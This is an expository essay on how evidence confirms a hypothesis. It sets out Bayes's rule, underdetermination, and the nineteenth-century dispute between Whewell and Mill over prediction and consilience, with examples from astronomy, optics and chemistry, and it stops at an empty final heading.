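# Consilience and testable prediction as standards for confirming a hypothesis

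## What does it take for evidence to confirm a hypothesis?

In the philosophy of science, confirmation is the support that evidence gives a hypothesis. Scientists can check only some of the consequences of a general claim, so they need a way to judge how strongly agreement with the facts supports it. The modern debate about this is ongoing and goes back to the nineteenth-century English philosophers William Whewell (1794–1866), a Cambridge polymath and historian of science, and John Stuart Mill (1806–1873).

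The orbits of Uranus and Mercury show why it is hard to say what confirms a hypothesis. By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's mechanics and supposed that an eighth planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it would have to be, and their work led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, also advanced faster than Newton's mechanics allowed. Astronomers again supposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the sun, and named it Vulcan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts that the approach that had worked for Uranus failed for Mercury, whose drift had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

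Before astronomers searched for Vulcan, there was good reason to take the hypothesis seriously. A planet of the right mass on the right orbit would push Mercury's perihelion forward by the observed amount, and the same reasoning had just led to the discovery of Neptune. But there was also reason to hesitate, because astronomers had chosen Vulcan's mass and orbit to match the observed drift, which made the agreement unsurprising.

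In this debate, a hypothesis is a supposition that goes beyond the evidence for it and has consequences we can check by observation. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it gives us any reason, however weak, to think it true. Confirmation is therefore much weaker than proof, and even a false hypothesis can be confirmed. For example, the drift in Mercury's orbit slightly confirmed the hypothesis that a planet called Vulcan existed, although there is no such planet.

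Accommodation means fitting a hypothesis to evidence already in hand, as astronomers fitted Vulcan to Mercury's drift. A prediction is a consequence of a hypothesis that its author did not use in forming it. In everyday speech a prediction also has to concern something nobody yet knows, and early philosophical writers used the word in roughly that way too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). Under the first definition, a fact that is already known can still be a prediction. General relativity also yields Mercury's drift, which astronomers had known about for decades, but on the account that the philosopher Elie Zahar gave in 1973, Einstein did not use the drift in building the theory. On that account, the drift was an accommodation for Vulcan and a prediction for general relativity. Philosophers call evidence use-novel if it was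 not used in forming the hypothesis.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

The usual tool for measuring support is a theorem that bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. It treats belief in a hypothesis as a probability between 0 and 1. To update that probability, multiply it by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the probability of the evidence overall, counting both the case where the hypothesis is true and the case where it is false. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

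P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. On the standard Bayesian view, evidence supports a hypothesis whenever the posterior is higher than the prior.

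Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.10, and the evidence is certain to turn up if the hypothesis is true but has a probability of 0.2 if it is false. The posterior is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90), or about 0.36. It may be easier to count cases. Out of 1,000 such hypotheses, 100 are true and all of them fit the evidence, while 900 are false and 180 of those fit it anyway. So 100 of the 280 hypotheses that fit are true, which is about 36%.

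The evidence has more than tripled the probability of the hypothesis, which is still more likely to be false than true. This result depends mostly on the 0.2, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Had that probability been 0.9, the posterior would have been only 0.11; at 0.02 it would have been 0.85. The hypothesis fits the evidence perfectly in all three cases, so the difference comes from how likely the same evidence was to turn up anyway. Whewell made the same comparison without the arithmetic. He wrote that the agreement of a prediction with what happens is "nothing strange, if the theory be true, but quite unaccountable, if it be not", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* illustrates with the discovery of Neptune.

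### Rivals that fit the same facts

A number like that 0.2 is an average over all the ways the hypothesis could be false, weighted by how probable each one is, so nobody can just look it up. Some of those ways may fit the evidence as well as the hypothesis does, a situation philosophers call underdetermination.

Evidence can rule out some hypotheses and still fit several others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The shopper can't have bought six oranges, which would have cost too much, but could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The same problem arises in research. Suppose that children who play more violent video games are also more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or something else,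 such as bullying, may cause both. Each of these would produce the correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't show which is right.

*Hypothesis and Consilience in the Nineteenth Century* (Coko, 2023) relates a point that William Stanley Jevons, an English economist and logician, made in 1874: infinitely many formulae agree with any given set of numbers, so a hypothesis about numerical data always has rivals. For example, doubling produces the series 2, 4, 8, and so does the formula n² − n + 2 for n = 1, 2 and 3. The next term is 16 by doubling and 14 by the formula, so one more observation would separate these two, but infinitely many other formulae would still agree with all four numbers.

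Bayes's rule shows how a rival of this sort affects the support. With the same prior of 0.10, suppose that the 0.2 came entirely from one rival hypothesis, which has a prior of 0.18 and also makes the evidence certain, while every other alternative makes the evidence impossible. (0.18 is a fifth of the 0.90 probability that the hypothesis is false, hence 0.2.) The evidence then raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.10 to 0.36 and that of the rival from 0.18 to 0.64. It confirms both, but the odds between them remain 10 to 18.

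### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There was more than one ground for doubting Vulcan, and discussions of confirmation often run the grounds together. They come down to these questions:

- Did anyone know the fact beforehand, and did the author of the hypothesis use it?
- Is the fact of a different kind from those that the hypothesis was formed to explain?
- Do rival hypotheses explain the fact equally well?

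Bayes's rule has trouble with facts that are already known. Once people know that something has happened, its probability is 1, and the formula returns a posterior equal to the prior. Read literally, it implies that no known fact can support any theory, so Mercury's drift did not support Einstein's. This is the problem of old evidence. In 1984 Colin Howson proposed calculating the support with the probabilities that would apply if the evidence were not yet known, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an extensive literature followed. A repair of this kind lets a known fact count as evidence. But knowing a fact is different from using it, as Mercury's drift showed, and it remains open whether a fact counts for less when the theorist used it. This is the dispute over predictivism, the view that evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly when predicted than when accommodated.

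The question about kinds concerns what Whewell called consilience, which occurs when a hypothesis accounts for, without adjustment, facts of a different kind from those it was formed to explain. Different kinds of facts are easier to illustrate than to define. Tides and planetary orbits seem unrelated until one learns that gravity explains both. Coko points out that neither Jevons nor the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined what makes facts different, though both valued varied evidence.

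Leaving rivals aside, the two distinctions (known or unknown, same kind or different kind) give four combinations, and Whewell's *Novum Organon Renovatum* (1858) has an example of each.

| | Same kind of fact as the hypothesis was formed to explain | Different kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact already known** | Newton's "fits" of light, and the colours of thin plates | Universal gravitation, and the precession of the equinoxes |
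| **Fact not yet known** | Epicycles, and future eclipses | The wave theory of light, and Newton's rings in polarised light |

Newton thought that light was a stream of particles and that they pass through alternating "fits" in which a surface readily transmits or readily reflects them. He devised and adjusted this idea to explain the colours of thin transparent plates. It explained them and also predicted the colours in many other cases, so a single hypothesis can have evidence in more than one cell. However, it could not explain the fringes at the edges of shadows.

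Ancient astronomers represented the motions of the planets with epicycles, which are circles whose centers move along other circles. The scheme correctly predicted eclipses, the kind of event it was meant to predict, although the heavens have no such structure.

Astronomers had known since antiquity about precession, a slow shift of the equinoxes against the stars. Whewell was struck that universal gravitation accounted for it, because the evidence for gravitation had come from an apparently remote source, the small disturbances that the sun and planets cause in one another's motions and the moon's. Although precession was already known, by Whewell's account it was not used to form the hypothesis, and in that sense it counts as a prediction.

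Newton's rings are the coloured circles that appear where a curved lens rests on flat glass. The wave theory implied that the rings would change in particular ways under polarised light, which vibrates in a single direction. François Arago and George Airy observed these changes.

Vulcan, proposed to explain Mercury's drift, belongs in the top left cell with the "fits". Evidence in the bottom right cell is the most impressive, but no cell guarantees that a hypothesis is true. Epicycles and "fits" were simply wrong, and Coko observes that Whewell's leading examples, Newton's gravitation and the wave theory, are not strictly true either.

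The table doesn't account for rival hypotheses. A fact can be unknown and of a new kind, and still follow from two incompatible hypotheses. It is hard to decide between them even by testing a case where their predictions differ. In the nineteenth century the French physicist Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. Light should travel faster in water if it was a stream of particles, and faster in air if it was a wave. Foucault found that it traveled faster in air, and physicists considered the matter settled. Pierre Duhem, a later French physicist and philosopher, disagreed. The particle hypothesis predicted a speed in water only when combined with many other assumptions, including some about how water acts on the particles. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, the experiment showed that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions was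 wrong, but not which, and physicists who wanted to could have built a particle theory that agreed with the result. The failed prediction about Uranus also left open which assumption was wrong, and it turned out to be the number of planets.

### Where Whewell and Mill stood

Whewell valued prediction as well as unification, contrary to a popular version of his dispute with Mill in which Whewell stands for unification and Mill for prediction. Whewell held that foretelling an unknown fact counts for more than explaining a known one. He ranked consilience higher still, and thought it was enough to show that a hypothesis is true. He also thought it took care of rival hypotheses, since he knew of no false hypothesis that had ever achieved it. Mill gave no special weight to prediction or to consilience. He thought it made no difference whether a fact was known or unknown, expected or unexpected,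 because, as Coko explains, some other hypothesis might account for it equally well. He demanded proof that no other hypothesis could account for the facts.

Both men asked when a hypothesis may be accepted as true, and neither worked with degrees of support like the 0.36 above. (Jevons was one of the few writers of their century to give up certainty as the mark of scientific knowledge.) Their disagreement still translates fairly well into Bayes's terms, as one mostly about P(E | not H), the probability that the evidence would have turned up if the hypothesis were false. Whewell thought that success with a new kind of fact makes this probability almost zero. Mill would not accept that until someone had ruled out the rival hypotheses.

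## What did Whewell claim for prediction and consilience?

Whewell's trust in consilience grew out of his view of induction, the reasoning that leads from particular facts to general laws. According to an account that goes back to Aristotle, we notice that several members of a class share a property and conclude that the whole class does. For example, Mercury, Venus and Mars move around the sun in ellipses, so we conclude that all planets do. Whewell objected in *Novum organon renovatum* that this account leaves out the hardest step, which is thinking of the ellipse in the first place.

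In *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences, Founded upon Their History*, Whewell used the word colligation, which means binding together, for any act of the intellect that establishes "a precise connexion among the phenomena which are presented to our senses". His favourite example was the orbit of Mars. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had recorded the planet's positions, but nothing yet connected them. Johannes Kepler worked through nineteen hypotheses about its motion, calculating the results of each, before he established that the path is an ellipse. He generalised only after that, from the observed positions to the whole orbit and from Mars to the other planets. Whewell compared the facts to pearls that will not hang together until someone provides a string. Once the facts are connected, people forget that someone had to supply the connection, and the ellipse comes to seem like one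 more fact about Mars.

Whewell thought that the mind supplies the conception that connects a set of facts. Each science depends on what he called Fundamental Ideas, such as space, time, cause and resemblance. A conception is one of these ideas adapted to a particular use. An ellipse, for example, is a form of the idea of space, and force is a form of the idea of cause. These ideas are undeveloped in our minds at first, and scientists clarify them by debating them and applying them to facts. Kepler could find an ellipse in Tycho's records partly because he already had a clear notion of one.

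Laudan (1981), in *William Whewell on the consilience of inductions*, identified consilience as one of the most important empiricist strains in Whewell's theory of science, and warned against the parody of Whewell as a pure rationalist and Mill as a pure empiricist. The ellipse came from Kepler's mind, but Tycho's observations could have ruled it out, as they had ruled out earlier hypotheses.

### Why colligation is more than guessing and testing

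Many twentieth-century readers thought Whewell held a simpler view, in which scientists guess a hypothesis by any means they like and then test its consequences. He gave them some reason to think so, since he called discoveries "happy guesses" and wrote that for most people trying wrong guesses is "the only way to hit upon right ones".

Laura Snyder, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Whewell, thinks these readers mistook his vocabulary. In his day a "conjecture" could be a conclusion reached by reasoning but not yet verified. Whewell did admit that thinking of several possible conceptions is partly conjecture. But on Snyder's reading, choosing among them is a matter of inference, and he allowed any kind of inference, including analogy and the elimination of alternatives. His treatment of Copernicus supports her. Aristarchus had also put the sun at the center, in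 the third century BCE, but Whewell called his theory a "hasty and imperfect hypothesis" and Copernicus's an induction, so how someone reached a hypothesis evidently mattered to him.

Snyder's reading also fits Kepler's case, since the hypotheses he rejected used much the same geometry as the one he kept. It fits some of Whewell's other passages less well. He wrote that the true supposition is often quite unlike the obvious ones, and that no rule can supply the sagacity needed to find it. Whewell seems to have thought that reasoning guides a discoverer's guesses but that no method produces them.

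### Four tests, from the weakest to the strongest

A scientist who has found a conception that binds the facts together still has to check whether it is the right one. Coko finds four tests for this in Whewell, each more severe than the one before.

Whewell's first test is whether the hypothesis agrees exactly with all the known facts it is meant to cover. Some versions of the epicycle scheme that Kepler considered came fairly close to the observations, and Whewell thought it fortunate for astronomy that Kepler insisted on a closer fit.

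Prediction of new facts of the same kind comes next. A general rule applies even to cases that haven't happened yet, so anyone who accepts the rule should be willing to use it to predict them. The law of refraction, for example, let mathematicians calculate what a new combination of lenses would do. Whewell said that success of this sort "cannot be the work of chance, but implies some large portion of truth". He had good reason to claim only a large portion, because chemists had used the theory of phlogiston, which he knew to be false, to predict the results of combining substances before anyone had tried it.

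The third test is consilience, and Whewell's clearest example may be the wavelength of light. Thomas Young, an English physicist, calculated it from the fringes at the edges of shadows and got a value very close to the one he had already calculated from the colours of thin plates. If light had no wavelength and the theory merely had a separate part fitted to each effect, there would have been no reason to expect the two parts to give the same number.

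The last test is whether a theory becomes simpler and more coherent as scientists extend it. The theory that light consists of particles did badly on this test. In its original form it explained reflection and refraction, but its supporters had to add Newton's "fits" and then complex attractions and repulsions for the fringes of shadows. Polarisation required particles with sides, and double refraction, in which a crystal splits one ray into two, required special forces from the axes of the crystal. Whewell compared such a theory to a machine whose parts do not fit: "They hold together only while he presses them." To explain polarisation, supporters of the wave theory also had to suppose that light vibrates across its direction of travel, but the same supposition then gave them the law of double refraction.

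This last test is hard to apply strictly. Whewell admitted that the behaviour of light in quartz seemed to require a new assumption in the wave theory too. He accepted it because it did not disturb the form of the theory, but he did not say how to measure such a disturbance. He was stricter with a theory of gases by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Its initial assumptions explained how the density and pressure of a gas depend on compression and heat. To explain latent heat, the heat that a substance absorbs when it melts or boils, it needed further assumptions that contributed nothing to the rest of the theory. Whewell concluded that Laplace's success with gases gave no evidence that the theory was true.

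Whewell regarded consilience and growing coherence as "hardly different". A hypothesis that already explains a new kind of fact needs no additions, so a theory that keeps achieving consilience also stays simple.

Whewell's friend, the English astronomer John Herschel, had said something similar in 1830. Herschel thought the best sign of a sound induction was confirmation from where people least expected it, or even from facts that had seemed to count against it. One example was a law that certain chemically similar compounds form crystals of the same shape. Two salts of sodium, an arsenate and a phosphate, appeared to break this law. A British chemist then found that they contained different proportions of water, made a phosphate with the same proportion as the arsenate, and got identical crystals. Another example was the speed of sound, for which physicists had calculated a value that was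 too low. Laplace realised that a sound wave heats the air by compressing it, and allowing for this heat closed the gap, so a law about heat gained support from acoustics. Herschel cared less than Whewell about where a hypothesis came from, provided that scientists checked it carefully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell disagreed in an 1831 review of Herschel's book, arguing that a hypothesis cannot be verified unless someone reached it by induction.

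### Newton's gravitation, one induction at a time

Whewell took Newton's law of gravitation as his model of consilience. According to Snyder, Whewell thought the law was reached in steps, beginning with separate inductions about different bodies.

One induction concerned Jupiter's moons, which follow a rule that Kepler had found for the planets: the square of the time a body takes to orbit is proportional to the cube of its distance from the center. Suppose one moon is four times as far from Jupiter as another. The cube of 4 is 64, which is the square of 8, so the outer moon takes eight times as long to go around. For a circular orbit, the acceleration towards the center is proportional to the distance divided by the square of the time. The outer moon's acceleration is therefore 4 ÷ 64, or a sixteenth, of the inner moon's. Because 16 is the square of 4, the force on a given mass must weaken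 with the square of the distance from Jupiter.

The planets' motions led to the same result for the sun, and here Whewell pointed to all three of Kepler's laws. The law relating orbital times to distances shows how the sun's force varies from one planet to another. The law that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times shows that the force points towards the sun. The elliptical shape of the orbit shows that the force on a single planet also varies as the inverse square of its distance from the sun.

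The moon connects the inverse-square force to falling bodies, which seem to be a separate subject. Near the ground, a dropped stone falls about 16 feet in the first second. The moon is roughly 60 times as far from the center of the earth as the stone is, so an inverse-square force would give it 1/3,600 of the stone's acceleration. The distance fallen grows with the square of the time, so in 60 seconds the moon should fall about 16 feet away from the straight line it would otherwise follow. Newton's first calculation gave 13 feet. Whewell, who mistakenly wrote "second" instead of "minute", admired him for laying the idea aside when he could easily have invented an excuse for the discrepancy. The usual explanation is that Newton had started with too small a figure for the size of the earth. With a better figure the two numbers agree, so by laying the idea aside he nearly lost a correct hypothesis.

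Each of these inductions arrived at an attraction that weakens with the square of the distance. Newton could then bring them under one law, that all bodies attract one another in this way. He didn't have to add anything to the law to explain the tides, because it implies that the sun and moon attract the sea and pull harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side. Whewell noted that the earth's flattened shape and the precession of the equinoxes required no addition to the law either.

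On Snyder's reading, Newton discovered that orbits, falling stones and tides belong together because they share a cause. Whewell thought such a discovery reveals a *vera causa*, or true cause, one whose existence we can show by evidence other than the effect we want to explain. Someone who doubts that gravity causes the tides can look to the planets for evidence that the force exists.

It is less clear what made these facts different in kind. Whewell also counted it as consilience that the force inferred from Kepler's third law, which relates the planets' orbital periods to their distances from the sun, explained the first two laws. All three laws describe planetary orbits, but he counted this case because nobody had seen a connection between them before. By that standard, whether two facts differ in kind depends partly on what people already know.

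The theory of phlogiston, by contrast, needed an extra assumption to fit the facts about weight. Eighteenth-century chemists supposed that combustible bodies contain phlogiston and give it off as they burn. The theory brought together many facts about burning and the formation of acids. Then chemists began to use the balance. Metals gain weight when they burn, which is hard to explain if they are losing a substance, and some chemists concluded that phlogiston had negative weight. Whewell thought that the wiser chemists took the need for this assumption as evidence that phlogiston did not exist. If burning adds oxygen to the metal, no such assumption is needed to explain the extra weight.

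A theory that needs an addition is not necessarily false. The astronomers who predicted Neptune also saved a theory by adding to it, but they added a planet, which Newton's theory already allowed for and which others could look for. Chemists had no reason to propose a substance with negative weight except to save phlogiston. Whewell's test allows for this difference, since he asked whether a theory already contains the elements that a new class of facts requires.

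### Whewell's reasons for trusting consilience

Whewell gave several arguments for treating consilience as proof of a hypothesis, and they need separate examination.

Whewell's most direct argument is that a false hypothesis could achieve consilience only by an incredible coincidence. A scientist can adjust a false hypothesis until it fits one class of facts, but can't have adjusted it to fit another class they weren't thinking about. "No accident could give rise to such an extraordinary coincidence," Whewell wrote, and he compared consilience to two people deciphering different inscriptions and arriving at the same alphabet. Coko replies that this argument explains why consilience compels belief but doesn't show that a false hypothesis could never achieve it. As Mill also insisted, our failure to imagine something does not make it impossible.

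Whewell himself supplied a case that the coincidence argument cannot settle. Newton had considered whether gravity was caused by an ether, a thin substance filling all space. Whewell granted that Newton could have assumed an ether throughout and still explained the facts. The hypotheses of gravity with and without an ether would then be equally consilient, and they can't both be true. Whewell answered that the law of attraction is certain "whatever image we may form to ourselves of" its ultimate cause. That seems right as far as it goes, but it narrows the conclusion. Luck is a poor explanation of Newton's success, so something in the theory must be right, but the coincidence argument alone can't show which part.

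Whewell's second argument was that, historically, the best theories had shown consilience and the false ones had not. Coko points out that no number of past cases could rule out a future exception. Whewell also had few cases. The theories he described as full of consilience were gravitation and the wave theory of light. If a quarter of all consilient theories were false, two picked at random would still have a better than even chance of both being true (0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56). And Whewell could not check the record independently, since in 1858 the main reason for believing these two theories was the evidence he was trying to assess.

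The clean record also depends on how one sorts the facts. Before the seventeenth century, people explained pumps, siphons, bellows and cupping-glasses by saying that nature abhors a vacuum. Whewell defended this doctrine because he thought a principle that could account for facts "so numerous and various" was unlikely to be altogether baseless. The doctrine seems to be a false hypothesis that achieved consilience, but he held that these facts belonged to one class, despite looking very different. Yet he counted tides and orbits as two classes, although they too could be called one class. He could have replied that Newton's law gives quantities, while the abhorrence of a vacuum didn't explain why a suction pump could not raise water more than about 32 feet. Even then, his classification would account for part of the clean record.

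Coko suspects that Whewell's certainty had a deeper source in his theology. Whewell believed that God made the world according to certain ideas and planted the germs of those ideas in human minds. He wrote in 1860 that our ideas match the facts because they "are given us by the same power which made the world". Unlike the other arguments, this would deal with the problem of rival hypotheses. If all our conceptions develop from ideas that God chose, their number is limited. And if God wants us to understand the world, he is unlikely to have made it so complicated that a wrong conception could fit two unrelated classes of facts. The link between this belief and Whewell's confidence in consilience is Coko's inference, but it would explain why Whewell never seriously considered that a future discovery might overturn a consilient theory.

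Even a reader who shares Whewell's faith may find a gap in this argument. Epicycles came from the same God-given ideas, since a circle is as much a conception of space as an ellipse is. God therefore allowed a wrong conception to fit one class of facts for many centuries, and Whewell needs to explain why God would never allow a wrong conception to fit two classes. Whewell also believed that studying the laws of nature strengthens our conviction that they have a divine author. Anyone who believed in God on that ground alone could not then use God to guarantee the laws.

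Without the theological argument, consilience is still good evidence. It makes luck an unlikely explanation for a hypothesis's success, and the theories that Whewell contrasted with gravitation did need repairs when scientists extended them to new kinds of facts. But nothing now guarantees that only one hypothesis can achieve consilience, and Coko concludes that the problem of underdetermination returns. Whewell also had a reply that did not mention God. In 1849, answering Mill, he challenged anyone to devise another hypothesis that would account for the irregularities of the moon's motion, or for the coloured fringes of shadows. He said that people had often issued this challenge and nobody had met it. This showed that rivals were hard to find, but not that none existed. Einstein's general theory of relativity, which nobody had yet thought of, also accounts for the moon's motion.

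## What did Mill demand of a hypothesis, and why did prediction not satisfy him?

In *A System of Logic*, Mill accepted that science could not do without hypotheses, and wrote that nearly every theory had once been one. But he would call a hypothesis proved only when no other could lead to the same results. He thought that neither a failure to find a rival nor a successful prediction could show this.

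The book first appeared in 1843, and Mill revised it for decades. By the seventh edition, in 1868, the chapter on hypotheses included a note on Darwin's theory of natural selection and replies to an 1860 book in which Whewell had responded to Mill.

### Three steps, and when a scientist may skip one

Mill thought that physics owed its greatest successes to what he called the Deductive Method, which has three steps. The first is induction, which establishes the law by which a cause acts. Coko explains that scientists do this by studying each cause separately, varying the circumstances and observing what changes. The second is ratiocination, in which they calculate what the causes should produce together in a particular case. The third is verification, in which they compare the calculated result with what actually happens, because they may have got a law slightly wrong or miscalculated.

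Mill's example was the comparison of the moon with a falling stone, which Whewell also admired. Astronomers infer the inverse-square law from the moon's motion, with some help from earlier deductions, then calculate how fast the moon would fall near the ground and check the answer against the fall of real stones. Mill was setting out the logical order of the proof, which he knew was not the order in which Newton had worked.

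Someone who relies on a hypothesis assumes a law instead of establishing it by induction, then works out its consequences and checks them. Mill allowed this only if no other law could lead to the same consequences, so that the facts imply the hypothesis as well as follow from it. When that condition is met, checking the consequences takes the place of the induction.

### Newton's proof as a Method of Difference

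Mill thought that scientists often meet this condition, and his model was Newton's work on the planets. Newton assumed that the force bending a planet's path points straight at the sun. He proved that Kepler's law of equal areas holds under such a force, and that it would fail under a force in any other direction. A modern formula for the rate at which the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out area shows why:

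change per second in the rate of sweeping = ½ × distance from the sun × sideways part of the acceleration

Only the sideways part of a force changes the rate, and every force has a sideways part unless it points at the sun.

Newton used the same method to find how the force varies with distance. Mill gives only the result, that no law except the inverse square agrees with Kepler's other two laws, but circular orbits show why the alternatives fail. By Kepler's third law, a planet four times as far from the sun as another takes eight times as long to go around. If the force weakened in simple proportion to the distance, the outer planet would take only four times as long, and if it weakened with the cube of the distance, sixteen times. In general, a force that weakens as the nth power of the distance makes the square of the orbital time proportional to the (n + 1)th power of the distance. Kepler's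 third law requires the cube, so n has to be 2.

Mill saw Newton's proof as a case of his Method of Difference, which compares two cases that are alike in everything except the presence of the supposed cause. A farmer can test a fertiliser this way by spreading it on one of two otherwise identical plots. In Newton's proof, the positive instance is the planets with a force directed at the sun, which sweep out equal areas in equal times. The negative instance is the same planets without such a force, which would not sweep out equal areas. Nobody can switch off the sun's attraction, so Newton obtained the negative instance by calculation. Mill thought a calculated instance was as good as an observed one, provided we can be sure what would have happened.

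For Mill, deducing the known facts from a hypothesis gives only the positive instance. To get the negative instance, a scientist has to show that the facts would have been different without the supposed cause, which means ruling out rival hypotheses. It doesn't matter whether anyone knew the facts beforehand. Newton used laws that Kepler had published decades earlier, so Mill's best example of a proved hypothesis did not involve predicting anything unknown.

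According to Mill, the exclusion succeeded because astronomers already knew that some force kept the planets from moving in straight lines and that its strength varied with distance. They were unsure only of its exact direction and the rate at which it changed with distance, and different answers lead to different orbits. Without that prior knowledge, Mill wrote, Newton's argument would not have proved its conclusion.

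For the same reason, Newton could not have begun with falling stones and inferred that an inverse-square force reaches to the moon. Such a force would explain how stones fall, but he could not have proved that no other force would. He first had to establish the law from the moon's own motion. Whewell was struck that two separate lines of evidence agreed, but Mill saw a law proved from one set of facts and then extended to another. Still, Coko notes that Mill thought a causal law reached by deduction becomes much more certain when it explains a complex effect that nobody had connected with it. But Mill meant laws deduced from known causes, and he did not give the same credit to a cause that was merely assumed.

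Even Newton's proof excludes less than Mill supposed. It depends on Kepler's laws, which are not exact because the planets also pull on one another. Astronomers could not have distinguished the observed orbits from those produced by a force very slightly different from the inverse square, so Newton ruled out only the rivals whose consequences differed noticeably.

### Hypotheses that can be proved, and causes that can be found

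Mill drew a general condition from Newton's case. A scientific hypothesis must not be destined to remain a hypothesis for ever, but must be capable of being "either proved or disproved by comparison with observed facts". This asks for more than risky predictions, or the later requirement that a scientific claim be open to refutation, because observation must also be able to prove the hypothesis. Mill's treatment of Descartes shows the difference. Descartes had supposed that whirlpools of fluid, which he called vortices, carry the planets around the sun. Observation refuted this, since comets pass freely through the regions where the vortices should have been. Mill still thought the hypothesis had been a bad one from the start, because no observation could have proved it.

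Mill thought that agreement with the facts was enough to prove some hypotheses. These included hypotheses that only describe something, such as Kepler's ellipse, and hypotheses about how one quantity varies with another, such as how the angle of light inside glass depends on the angle at which it strikes the surface. Mill wrote that any law of refraction other than the true one must have led to false results.

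That is too generous, because the facts exclude a false law only if someone has measured where its error is large enough to notice. For example, when light enters glass with a refractive index of 1.5, a false rule might divide the angle of arrival by 1.5 to get the angle inside the glass, with both angles measured from the perpendicular. For light arriving at 10 degrees, the false rule gives 6.67 degrees and the true law gives 6.65, a difference that an early experimenter could easily have missed. At 60 degrees the false rule gives 40 and the true law about 35, so the error is obvious. Jevons's point about formulae applies even when someone has made the measurements that exclude the false rule.

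Mill was stricter about hypotheses that name a cause. He held that explaining the facts is enough to establish such a hypothesis only if the cause really exists and we already know that it can influence the effect. If the cause is invented, he thought, the fact that we can deduce the facts from it is no evidence that it is real.

This was Mill's version of Newton's maxim that a scientist should admit only true causes, or *verae causae*. Whewell rejected the restriction, and Mill agreed that Whewell had easily shown Newton's idea of a true cause to be neither precise nor consistent. Newton had even broken the rule in his own theory of light. Mill also did not want to limit scientists to causes they already knew, since nobody could then discover a new one. He kept the requirement that scientists must eventually be able to detect the cause, and connect it with the effect, by independent evidence.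 Until they do, the hypothesis is only a conjecture, though it may help them decide where to look.

Vulcan meets this condition. Astronomers knew that planets disturb one another's orbits, and they could look for Vulcan with telescopes. A legitimate hypothesis can be false. Mill's example was the French physician François Broussais, who supposed that certain fevers begin in the lining of the digestive tract. Broussais was wrong, but Mill defended him for proposing something that others could check against the facts of the disease.

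Mill thought few people had followed the rules for hypotheses better than Darwin. He called natural selection a true cause, already proved capable of producing effects of the kind Darwin ascribed to it, though it was still uncertain whether it could produce them on so large a scale. Critics had accused Darwin of breaking the rules of induction. Mill answered that those rules apply to proof, and Darwin had never claimed to have proved his theory, so he had to follow only the rules for hypotheses.

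Mill also looked favorably on Laplace's theory of the solar system, in which the sun's atmosphere once extended past where the planets now orbit, then cooled, shrank and left behind rings that condensed into the planets. He said that the theory contained nothing strictly hypothetical, since cooling, contraction and gravitation are all familiar causes. He admitted that nobody had proved the rings would break off, and he rated the evidence well below that for geologists' theories. Mill could tolerate weak evidence for an event in the distant past as long as its causes were known.

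### Why successful predictions did not prove the ether

The wave theory explained light as vibrations in an ether, an elastic fluid supposed to fill all space. Mill complained that the only evidence for this fluid was its usefulness in explaining light, but he allowed that other evidence might turn up. Encke's comet returned at times that differed from the calculated ones, and some astronomers suspected that a thin medium was resisting its motion. Mill thought that if other bodies in the solar system gradually showed a similar discrepancy, the ether would come closer to being a true cause. Difficulties would remain, including whether the medium that resisted comets was the one that carried light.

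Supporters of the wave theory could point to its predictions. One, which experiments later confirmed, was that two rays of light can combine to produce darkness. Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the uninformed", and that it was strange for scientists to make much of them.

Mill thought that light must obey some of the same laws as waves in an elastic fluid, since otherwise the wave theory could not have explained so many facts. Given that, it's not surprising that the theory also fits one more fact, or twenty more. But two things can obey the same law without being the same thing. Gravity, illumination and radiant heat all weaken with the square of the distance, and nobody concludes that they work by the same mechanism. So the dark bands support the laws of the wave theory without showing that there is a fluid for the waves to travel in.

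In the Bayesian terms used earlier, Mill was comparing the hypothesis that light is a wave in an elastic ether with the hypothesis that light obeys the same equations but consists of something else. Both hypotheses make the dark bands certain, so observing the bands doesn't change the odds between them. The same is true of any consequence that follows from the equations alone, however surprising. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept much of the mathematics.

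Mill's argument works only against rivals of this kind. A successful prediction is still strong evidence against a set of rules fitted separately to each known effect of light, even if it cannot show what light is made of.

By the time of the 1868 edition, physicists had made the ether part of the new doctrine of the conservation of force, an early name for the conservation of energy, where it seemed to explain heat as well as light. This looks like a consilience, and Mill admitted that it gave the hypothesis a good deal of "apparent strength". But he remained unconvinced, for much the same reason as before. He thought the doctrine's essential claim, that heat, light and other forces can be converted into one another, was quite independent of any vibrating fluid, and he called the ether the weakest part of the system.

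Whewell had come close to giving up the ether. When the Scottish philosopher William Hamilton cited it as an example of matter without weight, Whewell answered in 1860 that light, heat and electricity are carried by agencies, which are not substances. Mill was delighted, and asked how an agency could undulate. If Whewell meant it, he wrote, then the wave theory claimed only that light follows laws strikingly like those of waves, and they had nothing left to disagree about. Mill went too far, since they would still have disagreed about how to establish such laws, but his reply shows that much of their quarrel over prediction concerned the ether rather than the laws.

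### The inscription with two meanings

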